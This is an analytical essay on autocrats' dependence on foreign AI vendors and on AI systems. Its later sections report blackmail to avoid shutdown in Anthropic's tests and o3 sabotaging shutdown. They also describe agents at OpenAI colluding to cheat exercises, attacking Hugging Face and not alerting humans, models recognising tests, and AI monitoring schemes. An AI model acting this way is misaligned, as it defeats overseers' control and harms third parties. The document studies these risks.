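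The appeals court's reasoning matters to any government that hopes to avoid a vendor's control by running the vendor's model on its own isolated computers. *When the court said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that an Anthropic executive testified that Claude ran this way at the Pentagon, so the company could not access it remotely, switch it off or update it without the Pentagon's knowledge. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court still found that Anthropic could influence the model, because the company had trained it and could in theory supply updates.

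According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms. Anthropic later resolved the refusals. An autocrat who runs a foreign model on his own servers could also face refusals, because disconnecting the model from its vendor doesn't change what the vendor trained it to refuse.

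Anthropic's restriction on surveillance protected Americans, so it would not stop a foreign ruler from watching his own citizens, though other terms might. Its restriction on autonomous weapons would stop him from using the model to run a machine guard, the one form of automation that could end his dependence on his soldiers.

Vendors have also enforced their terms against foreign security services. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The next month Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud and AI services because the company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere by then. Microsoft acted only after journalists exposed the surveillance, so an autocrat who kept such work secret and had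 a second supplier could probably evade this kind of restriction for a long time.

### Changing the model

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests for signs of danger. The classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and an older model answers instead. A vendor that wanted to hurt a particular customer could make a similar change without notifying them.

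The best-known test of whether a model serves some users worse than others comes from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company. In November 2025 it published an experiment with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. CrowdStrike gave the model programming tasks, with and without details that the Chinese government considers politically sensitive, and checked the code for security flaws. Without such details, about 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, in about 45% of cases.

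Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether this was deliberate. An essay in the Cypriot newspaper Philenews suggests that a model could absorb hostility to Uyghurs from the Chinese internet without anyone intending it. It adds that even an accident would show that targeted manipulation is possible. CrowdStrike is a security company with an interest in publicising such risks, but other researchers can repeat the test because the model is public.

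CrowdStrike ran the published model itself, so the code got worse without DeepSeek seeing the requests or intervening. A ruler who copied the model onto his own computers would copy the weakness as well. But his copy couldn't get worse in response to a new quarrel with Beijing, whereas a vendor could update a rented model the next day.

The ruler could also easily miss a difference of this size. If 19% of ordinary programs and 27% of sensitive ones are vulnerable, an inspector has to check about 400 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A ministry that noticed a few vulnerable programs would probably blame its programmers.

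### Seeing what the ruler asks

A vendor can usually keep a copy of any question sent to a model on its computers. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, which helps it investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. After the June dispute, it also promised to notify the US government of significant patterns of misuse. This doesn't mean that American officials read foreign ministers' questions, and there is no public evidence that a vendor has spied on a ruler this way.

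Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant or court order can obtain data from American companies even if the companies store it abroad. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director told a French senator under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement, but that it had never happened.

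A ruler's questions may reveal more than his files. If he asks an AI which general could replace him, a foreign intelligence service that sees the question learns whom he fears and whom to approach. It could also use that access to warn him of a plot, if it wanted him to stay in power.

Encryption and contracts can keep most of a vendor's staff from reading a customer's conversations, but the vendor still knows how much the customer uses its service. In the Israeli case, Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records and had not looked at the unit's data. A foreign observer might learn quite a lot from a sudden rise in the interior ministry's usage at three in the morning.

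### What the United Arab Emirates has bought

The UAE has more money and computing power than almost any other autocracy, but its AI programme still depends heavily on American companies. Its largest AI project is a data centre in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt. The Abu Dhabi technology group G42 is building it, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Gunitsky concludes that American companies under American law will run the infrastructure that the country's AI ambitions depend on.

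The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm lists the 17 partners in FedAI, the government's platform for AI agents. Five are American (Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Oracle and IBM) and one, Cohere, is Canadian. Four more are G42 and companies in its group. G42's chairman is Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, so the ruling family has made one of its members an intermediary between the government and many of its foreign suppliers.

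The prime minister calls FedAI "unified, secure and sovereign", as quoted in The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026). This is partly true, since the platform will host open-weight models inside the country and the government plans to keep most of its agents on its own infrastructure. That should make it much harder for a foreign company to read the government's data or cut off its access without warning.

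But a ruler who keeps the computers at home may still not control the software. In *Inception42, Microsoft move agentic AI from pilots to government, enterprise operations*, a company announcement published by Zawya, Microsoft and a G42 company promise to process all data within the country. Microsoft's engineers will help set up the system, and officials will use the agents through Microsoft's office software. If Washington ordered Microsoft to withdraw, the data would still be in Abu Dhabi, but officials might be unable to use the agents.

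Sensitive work is the hardest to move onto computers the government controls. In Computer Weekly, the analyst Manish Ranjan says the UAE already has most of the computing capacity it needs for large numbers of agents. But Roushdy, of Reem Finance, warns of a shortage of sovereign computing power, particularly for sensitive tasks. A permit office can accept a foreign cloud, but the security services, which have the most reason to avoid one, may not find enough computing power under the government's control.

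Switching vendors also gets harder as officials learn to use one company's products. Nine companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture, will train UAE federal employees, according to WAM's *UAE government launches partnerships to build Agentic AI expertise across federal government* (2026). The employees will gain some general skills, but they will presumably practise on the software of the companies training them.

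### Ways out, and what they cost

A ruler can reduce a vendor's power by changing where the model runs or who supplies it.

| Arrangement | Can the vendor cut it off suddenly? | Who limits its use? | Who decides on updates? | Who could see the questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign model rented over the internet | Yes | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor |
| Foreign closed model on isolated government computers | Not easily | The vendor, through training and contract | The government, from what the vendor offers | Government engineers |
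| Open-weight model run at home | No | The government, once engineers remove unwanted refusals | The government | Government engineers |
| National model | No | The government | The government | Government engineers |

The options in the last two rows look best for the ruler, but both leave him dependent on domestic engineers, whom he may also fear, and on computer chips, which almost every autocracy imports.

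A government can run an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but it gives up some quality because the best closed models are still ahead in 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average, though the gap may be larger or smaller for a particular job. When Anthropic tested several models on the software flaws from the June dispute, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. A model a year behind the frontier could still draft most ministry letters well. A lag matters more when an opponent has the better model, for instance if a foreign intelligence service uses it to break into the palace's computers.

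Chips give foreign governments a slower kind of leverage. Companies need a licence from Washington to export the most advanced American-designed chips to the Gulf. If Washington stops granting licences, the chips already in the country keep working. If a tenth of them failed each year, the ruler would still have 81% after two years, which would give him time to negotiate or find another source. But he couldn't add chips in the meantime, and new models might need more computing power than he had left.

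Using several vendors protects a ruler if one company withdraws, but not if a government orders all of them to. Suppose each American vendor has a 3% chance each year of withdrawing for its own reasons, and Washington has a 2% chance of ordering all American vendors to withdraw. With one vendor, the ruler's yearly risk of losing service is 4.9%. With three American vendors, the risk of losing all service is still 2.0%, almost all of it from Washington. Adding a Chinese vendor with the same 4.9% risk, independent of the others, would reduce that to about 0.1%. FedAI's five American partners therefore protect the UAE well against one company's withdrawal but offer little protection against the US government. Each extra vendor may also see some of the questions the ruler's government asks.

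**Chinese suppliers** are less likely to object to mass surveillance, and their best open-weight models are free to download. But China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so a ruler who rents from a Chinese vendor depends on Beijing instead of Washington. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had built and equipped, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it.

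A ruler who wants the best American chips may have to give up his Chinese suppliers. G42 told the *Financial Times* in December 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it four months later.

**A national model** costs the most and can still rely on foreign technology. The UAE's Technology Innovation Institute trained its Falcon 180B model on Amazon's cloud in 2023. In 2025 another Emirati institute, working with G42, released K2 Think, built on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Adapting foreign work is sensible and much cheaper than starting from nothing. A country that wanted to train a frontier model from scratch would need a huge supply of chips, so it would depend on the goodwill of whoever sells them.

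### Are vendors a foreign guard?

Depending on foreign AI vendors may be less risky than it sounds for a ruler who fears betrayal. Gunitsky compares them to the foreign guards that rulers have long hired to protect against coups. Such a guard has no local faction and no claim to the throne, and may have nowhere to go if the ruler falls. A vendor seems even safer by this standard. Microsoft, for example, doesn't want to govern the UAE, and no Emirati officer would follow its chief executive into a coup.

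The practice is still common in the Gulf. Contract soldiers make up about 85% of Qatar's forces, and Omanis and Yemenis make up about 70% of the UAE's enlisted men, according to figures quoted in Opalo's *A Look at Contract Foreign Soldiers Among Gulf States*. Fear of coups is only one reason for it. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) notes that the three richest Gulf states have the highest shares of foreign soldiers, and that their citizens rarely want menial military jobs. Hiring foreigners doesn't guarantee a ruler's survival. Muammar Qaddafi relied heavily on them in 2011 and still fell, as Michaels observes in *Private military firms, the American precedent, and the Arab Spring*.

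Even Byzantium's Varangian Guard began with troops sent by another ruler. In 988 Emperor Basil II was losing a civil war against his own generals. Prince Vladimir of Kyiv sent him several thousand warriors in return for marriage to Basil's sister. The warriors helped Basil win and became the core of the guard. Once they had settled in Constantinople, though, they lived on the emperor's pay, and Kyiv's ruler was too far away to order them home.

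An AI vendor's leaders and most of its engineers stay in its home country, where the ruler can't arrest them, and its computers often stay there too. In March 2013, by Opalo's account, Bahrain sacked and deported 180 Pakistani servicemen for breaches of discipline, and the rest of its forces carried on. But a ruler who expels his AI vendor may lose the whole service. Unlike most palace guards, who have one employer, the vendor also has other customers.

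The main difference is whom the foreigners obey in a crisis. Anthropic thought the June order was a mistake but followed it within hours. A vendor's loyalty is therefore of limited use to the ruler, because its home government can overrule it. Some mercenaries are also subject to their home governments, though a soldier abroad can ignore his government more easily than a listed company in California can. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Eurasia Security Watch* (2011) reported that Erik Prince's force for Abu Dhabi was to have 800 men. American citizens need a licence from Washington to train foreign troops.

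So the vendor protects the ruler well as long as its home government wants the ruler to stay, but that can change. In 1963 American officials let South Vietnamese generals know that the United States would not try to stop a coup against its ally, President Ngo Dinh Diem, and the generals overthrew and killed him. Officers could draw a similar conclusion from a public withdrawal of AI. In Singh's account of coups, each officer acts on what he expects the others to do, and they would all see at the same time that the ruler had lost a foreign backer and some of the systems the government runs on.

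A foreign government may prefer to keep the ruler in office and threaten to cut off his AI unless he makes a concession, such as voting its way at the United Nations or ending a Chinese contract. If it carried out the threat, it would lose this leverage, and every other foreign customer would start looking for alternatives. The threat is therefore most believable when the government cares more about the dispute than about its companies' sales.

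### What the vendor needs from the ruler

Vendors also depend on some rulers, which gives rich autocrats some bargaining power. AI companies need enormous amounts of capital, electricity and land, and Abu Dhabi can supply all three faster than most democracies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. In July 2025 Wired published an internal message in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek Gulf investment. He acknowledged that investors who might fund the next round can gain influence over a company even without formal control. If he is right, a vendor could hesitate to enforce its terms against a government that owns shares in it.

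The data centre in Abu Dhabi also gives the government some leverage over OpenAI. If OpenAI withdrew, the government could seize the buildings, power supply and chips and run an open-weight model, though it would lose access to spare parts and probably to new chips. It might not get OpenAI's own models, which the company could encrypt or delete.

These advantages give the ruler much more influence over the company than over Washington, which gains less from the sale and has more to worry about. To influence Washington, the ruler has to offer what states want from each other, such as military bases, oil or investment. Bahrain already hosts the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet. Its royal family relies on the United States to deter outside attack and staffs its police and army with foreigners, according to the NUS Middle East Institute's *The Baloch Network behind Bahrain's Regime Stability*.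 Renting American AI would deepen a dependence on the United States that the family accepted long ago.

A poor autocracy without oil or a useful harbour has much less to offer. A vendor could drop its ruler without losing much money, and he couldn't afford a national model or a large stock of chips. He would probably do best to use a free open-weight model on modest computers and keep enough human officials to run the state when those computers failed.

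## Could the AI systems themselves betray or control the ruler?

A ruler who owned his computers, trusted his engineers and had no foreign vendor would still depend on the AI system itself. It could act against him even if, as the case for replacing officials assumed, it had no ambition or faction of its own. Suppose he tells the system to keep him in office. It might hide his illness from his ministers, which he would welcome, and later hide a bad diagnosis from him, because he might resign if he knew. It would be following his instruction, but he would lose the chance to decide for himself whether to resign.

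### Manipulating one man

Harari, who suggested in 2018 that AI could favour dictatorships, has since made the best-known argument that it also threatens dictators, in his book *Nexus* (2024) and an article for WIRED. He points out that autocracies control people through fear, which doesn't work on an algorithm. For example, Russia's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, but Russians know not to rely on it. A chatbot trained on the constitution might take that guarantee literally, and the police couldn't deter it with the threat of prison.

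This is the weaker half of his argument, because developers can control much of what a model says without using terror. The Chinese and Russian models that refuse political questions do so mainly because of how companies trained or restricted them. But training can correct only behaviour that somebody has noticed or foreseen.

The stronger half is that an AI system would have to deceive very few people in a dictatorship. In SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview about the book, Harari says that an AI that manipulated an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. In a dictatorship, it would have to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". To illustrate with invented numbers, an AI with a 30% chance of deceiving any one authority would succeed less than 1% of the time if it had to deceive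 four of them independently, but 30% of the time against a ruler who decides alone.

*Nexus* describes a hypothetical security algorithm that warns a dictator that his defence minister, who has always seemed loyal, is about to have him killed. It asks for permission to kill the minister first. If the dictator believes such warnings, the algorithm controls him, but if he ignores a true one, he will be killed.

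The algorithm could get the ruler to kill the minister even if he thought the accusation was probably false. Suppose he would certainly lose office if he ignored a real plot, while killing the minister, guilty or not, would provoke a successful revolt 20% of the time. He is then safer killing the minister whenever he thinks the chance of guilt is above 20%. In the earlier example of a state with 20 plotters among its officials, only 8% of alarms were correct at the medium threshold, so a ruler who remembered that would refuse. But one intercepted call could raise his estimate above 20%, and he might have to rely on the AI to tell him whether the call was real.

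Harari compares this ruler to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who moved to the island of Capri in AD 26. Sejanus, the commander of the Praetorian Guard, controlled much of the information that reached him there and used accusations of treason to destroy rivals. Tiberius had Sejanus executed five years later. According to the ancient historian Josephus, his sister-in-law Antonia had sent Tiberius a letter of warning with a slave she trusted. If an AI system had sorted the emperor's post, he might never have seen her warning.

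Harari thinks the only thing such a takeover still needs is for the people at the top to trust the algorithm enough. Autocrats don't trust easily, which gives them some protection. But their distrust is mostly of people, and they might trust an AI that had correctly identified a few plotters more than they trust anyone in the cabinet.

### How persuasive is AI?

Recent experiments suggest that AI systems are already very good at changing people's minds. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

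An earlier study led by Hackenburg, published in 2025, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A ruler who wants many facts before he decides could therefore be easier to mislead than he thinks.

Getting a stranger to give to charity is much easier than getting a ruler to arrest his defence minister. The ruler has more to lose, and any other advisers he still has will argue back. But the AI could talk to him every day for years and learn which arguments work on him. Nobody has tested persuasion under those conditions. In the experiments, researchers also asked the AI to persuade people, so the results don't show that an AI would try to manipulate a ruler on its own initiative.

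A review of *Nexus* published by Barcelona City Council argues that Harari wrongly attributes intent to AI, because AI remains a tool that depends on goals set by humans. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari calls AI an "alien agent" instead of a tool. The reviewer is right about where the goals come from, but people can set a harmless goal and get harmful behaviour. Harari's own example is Facebook, which gave its algorithms the goal of keeping people on the site. In Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, the algorithms promoted hateful conspiracy theories, which fuelled ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya minority.

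### Simulated loyalty

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because their usual methods of control don't work on it. The police can't put an AI agent on trial, jail it or force a confession out of it, and it may be able to copy itself elsewhere. Veitch's other reason is that AI can simulate loyalty, honour or commitment to a cause but cannot feel them, so its "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in human terms.

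A ruler might reply that his ministers have been simulating loyalty for years, and that he needs predictable obedience, not affection. This seems right for routine work, but Veitch's objection matters more in a crisis that nobody has rehearsed. A bodyguard who loves the ruler will try to save him even in circumstances neither of them imagined. Developers can reward an AI for loyal behaviour only in situations they think of, so it may behave differently in a real coup.

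A ruler can also punish a disobedient AI system, in a sense, by having it deleted or retrained. This changes what happens after a betrayal, but the threat may not deter the first one in the way that fear of execution deters a general. Results from a well-known set of tests suggest that the threat could even make betrayal more likely.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Researchers ran the scenario many times and counted how often the model blackmailed him.

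| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% |

In this version, the firm was also changing direction in a way that conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions. Either the threat of replacement or the conflict of goals could be enough to produce harmful behaviour, and models that faced neither almost never misbehaved. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

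The researchers had built the scenario to leave the models few other options, and a model may treat an unlikely story as fiction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning, and 6.5% of the time when it called the situation a test. Anthropic knew of no such case in actual use at the time, according to extracts reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

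Anthropic reported that its models from autumn 2025 onwards rarely or never blackmailed anyone in this test, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. But the newer models were also better at recognising tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more when researchers suppressed the internal signals by which it seemed to recognise them. Similarly, if a ruler staged a fake coup to test his AI, it might behave well only because it had recognised the test.

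### Agents that joined together

The largest known case of AI agents coordinating against their developer's wishes took place at OpenAI in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs it from about 1,300 of the agents' records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control.

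OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents separate hacking exercises and meant each agent to work alone. Many of the exercises were impossible. An agent with an impossible exercise found a place where others could read its messages, and asked for help. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, mostly about how to cheat on the exercises. About 700 of them later joined an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the exercises were scored.

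The agents were surprisingly well organised. The first handed its work to another with a larger computing budget, which became the chief coordinator and issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The group developed rules for claiming tasks and vetoing one another's plans. Some agents deliberately ruined their own chances in the exercise to get information for the rest.

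This looks more like a faction than it should if the argument for replacing officials is right. The agents may have cooperated simply because OpenAI had trained them to in some circumstances. But a ruler would have the same problem whether they cooperated because of training or something more like solidarity.

The way the agents joined the attack also resembles Singh's account of officers in a coup. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part, and newcomers joined quickly once it was under way. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their instructions. One decided to continue because its exercise was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

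A few agents did hold back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. But although hundreds of agents at OpenAI knew about the attack for days, the investigators found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none that did. This matters to a ruler, who often survives a plot because one of the plotters loses his nerve and talks.

However, the agents were trying to pass a test, and had no political aim or ruler to betray. OpenAI had also asked them to practise hacking, with some safeguards turned off, so their behaviour may be weak evidence of how agents that process budgets would act. Greenblatt emphasises in a separate summary that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automated scorer. Still, one of the investigators describes the incident as a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in Planned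 Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

OpenAI has since held back a newer model over a related problem. In September 2026 Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. It is encouraging that the company found the problem in testing, before customers had the model, but somebody had to tell its leaders that the model wasn't safe to release. In a personalist regime, that person would have to tell the ruler that the AI he had been promising for two years would be delayed.

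### Ten officials or ten copies

An autocrat who replaces many officials with copies of one model also changes how betrayals are likely to occur. Suppose, as an invented example, that he has ten officials, each with an independent 20% chance of being disloyal, and that a plot needs six of them. The chance that at least six are disloyal is about 0.6%.

He then replaces the officials with ten copies of one model. There is a 2% chance that the model has a flaw that would make it side with a challenger in a crisis. Each copy is a tenth as likely to be disloyal as an official was. But if one copy has the flaw, they all do, so the chance that a plot has enough support is also 2%, about three times what it was with the officials.

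Disloyalty among human officials is correlated, though, because a lost war or a rumour that the ruler is dying can turn many of them against him at once. Suppose such a panic raises each official's probability of disloyalty to 0.5. The table shows how much difference these panics make.

| Who serves the ruler | Average number disloyal | Chance that at least six are |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent officials | 2.0 | 0.6% |
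| Ten officials, with a panic one year in 50 | 2.1 | 1.4% |
| Ten officials, with a panic one year in 20 | 2.2 | 2.5% |
| Ten copies of one model | 0.2 | 2.0% |
| Five copies each of two models with independent flaws | 0.2 | 0.04% |

If panics are rare, the copies are still more dangerous than the officials, but by a smaller margin. If panics come about every 20 years, the officials are slightly more dangerous. The comparison therefore depends on how often a regime suffers panics as well as on the AI.

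The numbers also don't account for how hard it is for people to organize a plot. Six disloyal officials have to find one another, and any of them might approach the wrong colleague. Six copies of a flawed model could all react the same way to the same event without communicating. The ruler would also get less warning. With two disloyal officials in an average year, he will occasionally catch one and tighten his precautions, but 98% of the time there would be no disloyalty among the copies for him to find.

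But copies are easier to test than a defence minister, who can't be put through thousands of rehearsals. If a flaw appears in one out of 1,000 simulated crises, it has about a 95% chance of showing up at least once in 3,000 simulations, and fixing it in one copy fixes it in all of them. The weakness of this method is that the model, like Claude Sonnet 4.5, may be able to tell a rehearsal from a real crisis.

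### Dependence without a plot

A ruler could also lose control to AI systems that never plot or deceive anyone. If they do most of the thinking for his government, the people around him will gradually forget how to do it themselves.

There is some early evidence from medicine that people lose skills when they rely on AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations. A few months afterwards, they found them in only 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients might explain part of the decline. If the effect is real, it appeared within months in people who had spent years doing the work unaided. A young official who had always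 used AI would never have learned to do the work without it.

As officials retire, the government would gradually lose its ability to plan a budget without AI. If a tenth of the officials who can do this leave each year and nobody trains successors, 59% remain after five years and 35% after ten. The ruler might not notice, since the budgets would keep arriving on time.

The ruler would also find it harder to get a second opinion. A minister who disagreed with the AI's advice would probably prepare his case with the help of an AI, perhaps the same one. Even an official who reached his own view might hesitate to defend it. He could blame the AI if he followed its advice and the policy failed, but he would have no such excuse if he went against the ruler's favourite adviser and was wrong.

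Eventually it might be impossible to find out why the government did something. The investigation at OpenAI gives some idea of the difficulty. Many of the agents' records were far too long for a person to read, so the three investigators had AI systems read them, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing over six days. The AI produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. They still think the work would have been infeasible without it. Their AI analyst was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no specific lies but weren't confident that they would have detected any.

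A ruler would have much less time to review each decision. Suppose his AI agents make 50,000 decisions a day and he reviews 500 of them at random. At a minute each, this would take him more than eight hours. If 100 of the decisions are bad in the same way, he has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. If a single decision puts him in danger, such as moving a loyal regiment out of the capital, he has a 1% chance of seeing it. He could ask the AI to show him the important decisions, but then he would be relying on its judgment of which ones to show him.

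### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process for humanity as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and run offices. As AI takes over these roles, economies and states need people less and face less pressure to consider their wishes. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI seizing power. Companies and governments that delegate more to AI do better than those that delegate less, so each has a reason to delegate more.

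Replacing people with AI would at first suit an autocrat, who would need fewer taxpayers and soldiers and could ignore them more safely. But if his government works just as well when he doesn't read his official papers, his decisions are no longer needed either. If a rival state's AI responds to a border incident within minutes, he may have to let his own AI do the same and find out afterwards.

Kings have lost power this way to human servants. By the early eighth century the Merovingian kings of the Franks had left government to an official called the mayor of the palace. Einhard, a courtier to their successors who had reason to mock them, later wrote that the king sat on his throne and gave foreign ambassadors the answers he had been taught. In 751 the mayor of the palace, Pippin, deposed the last Merovingian king and took the crown. An AI system might have no use for the title, so the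 ruler could stay on the throne for life without governing.

It is hard to say when delegation becomes loss of control. A ruler who lets AI run everything and is happy with the results may feel more powerful than ever. A reasonable test is whether he can reverse one of the AI's decisions and find people able to carry out the reversal. The later Merovingian kings would have failed this test because their soldiers followed the mayor of the palace.

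### Could the ruler switch it off?

A ruler can switch off AI systems that act against him, but he first has to know that something is wrong. Most of the agents attacking Hugging Face in July 2026 stopped running at about the same time on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, and the attack soon died down. But OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July, eight days later, that its own agents had probably been responsible. A ruler may have less time than that to discover a problem.

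Stopping one group of agents doesn't remove the tendency that brought them together, either. OpenAI had already erased an earlier message board on 6 July, when it replaced its agents' system after an outage. It restarted its experiments the next day, and by 8 July the new agents had built another message board.

Some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in seven. The most likely explanation is that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks, which doesn't require any wish to survive. An AI carrying out tasks for a ruler could resist shutdown for the same reason.

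The larger problem for a dependent ruler is that the off switch protects him only as long as he keeps people who can do without the AI. In the earlier worked example, his yearly risk of losing office was 20% without the AI, or 10.9% with the loyal mediocrity in its place. If the AI's yearly chance of bringing him down had risen to 10%, his total risk with it would be about 13.6%. That is higher than his risk with the mediocrity but lower than his risk with no replacement, so he should switch the AI off only if he still has the mediocrity.

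### Could several models check one another?

The table above suggests that a second model would help a great deal. If two models have independent flaws, a plot that needs both has a 0.04% chance of finding enough support, instead of 2% with one model. But the flaws may not be independent, because companies train their models on much of the same text by similar methods. If a flaw in one model means a 25% chance of the same flaw in the other, the figure rises to 0.5%, which is still much lower than 2%.

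The OpenAI incident is a reason for caution. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models cooperated on the same message board, and neither reported the other. However, both came from one company, and models from rival developers might have behaved differently. Also, nobody had asked the two models to act as guards.

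A more promising arrangement is to use an older, weaker model as the guard. *AI Control* (2023), by Greenblatt and colleagues, tested ways to safely use a capable model that might be trying to sabotage its work. A weaker, trusted model checked the code that the capable model wrote and passed the most suspicious pieces to humans. This caught most attempts to hide flaws. But the method needs a few trustworthy people who can judge the suspicious cases, and a ruler who had such people would have less reason to replace his officials.

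### What if alignment succeeds?

The best case for an autocrat is that researchers learn to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. He could then stop worrying about blackmail and secret message boards. The remaining risk would come from the people who built and ran the system, who could have given it a secret loyalty.

However, leading developers don't intend their models to obey one man in everything. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic instructs the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The more reliably Claude follows this instruction, the less useful it will be to a ruler who wants to postpone an election indefinitely. He would need a model aligned to him instead.

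Even a perfectly obedient AI system would have to determine who the ruler was. When Ben Ali's seven doctors certified in 1987 that President Bourguiba was unfit to govern, a system loyal to the president would have had to decide whether Bourguiba still held the office. If he had told it to ignore all doctors, it would have kept obeying him however confused he became. Telling it to obey a successor once he was unfit would have let Ben Ali gain control of it by convincing it that Bourguiba was unfit.
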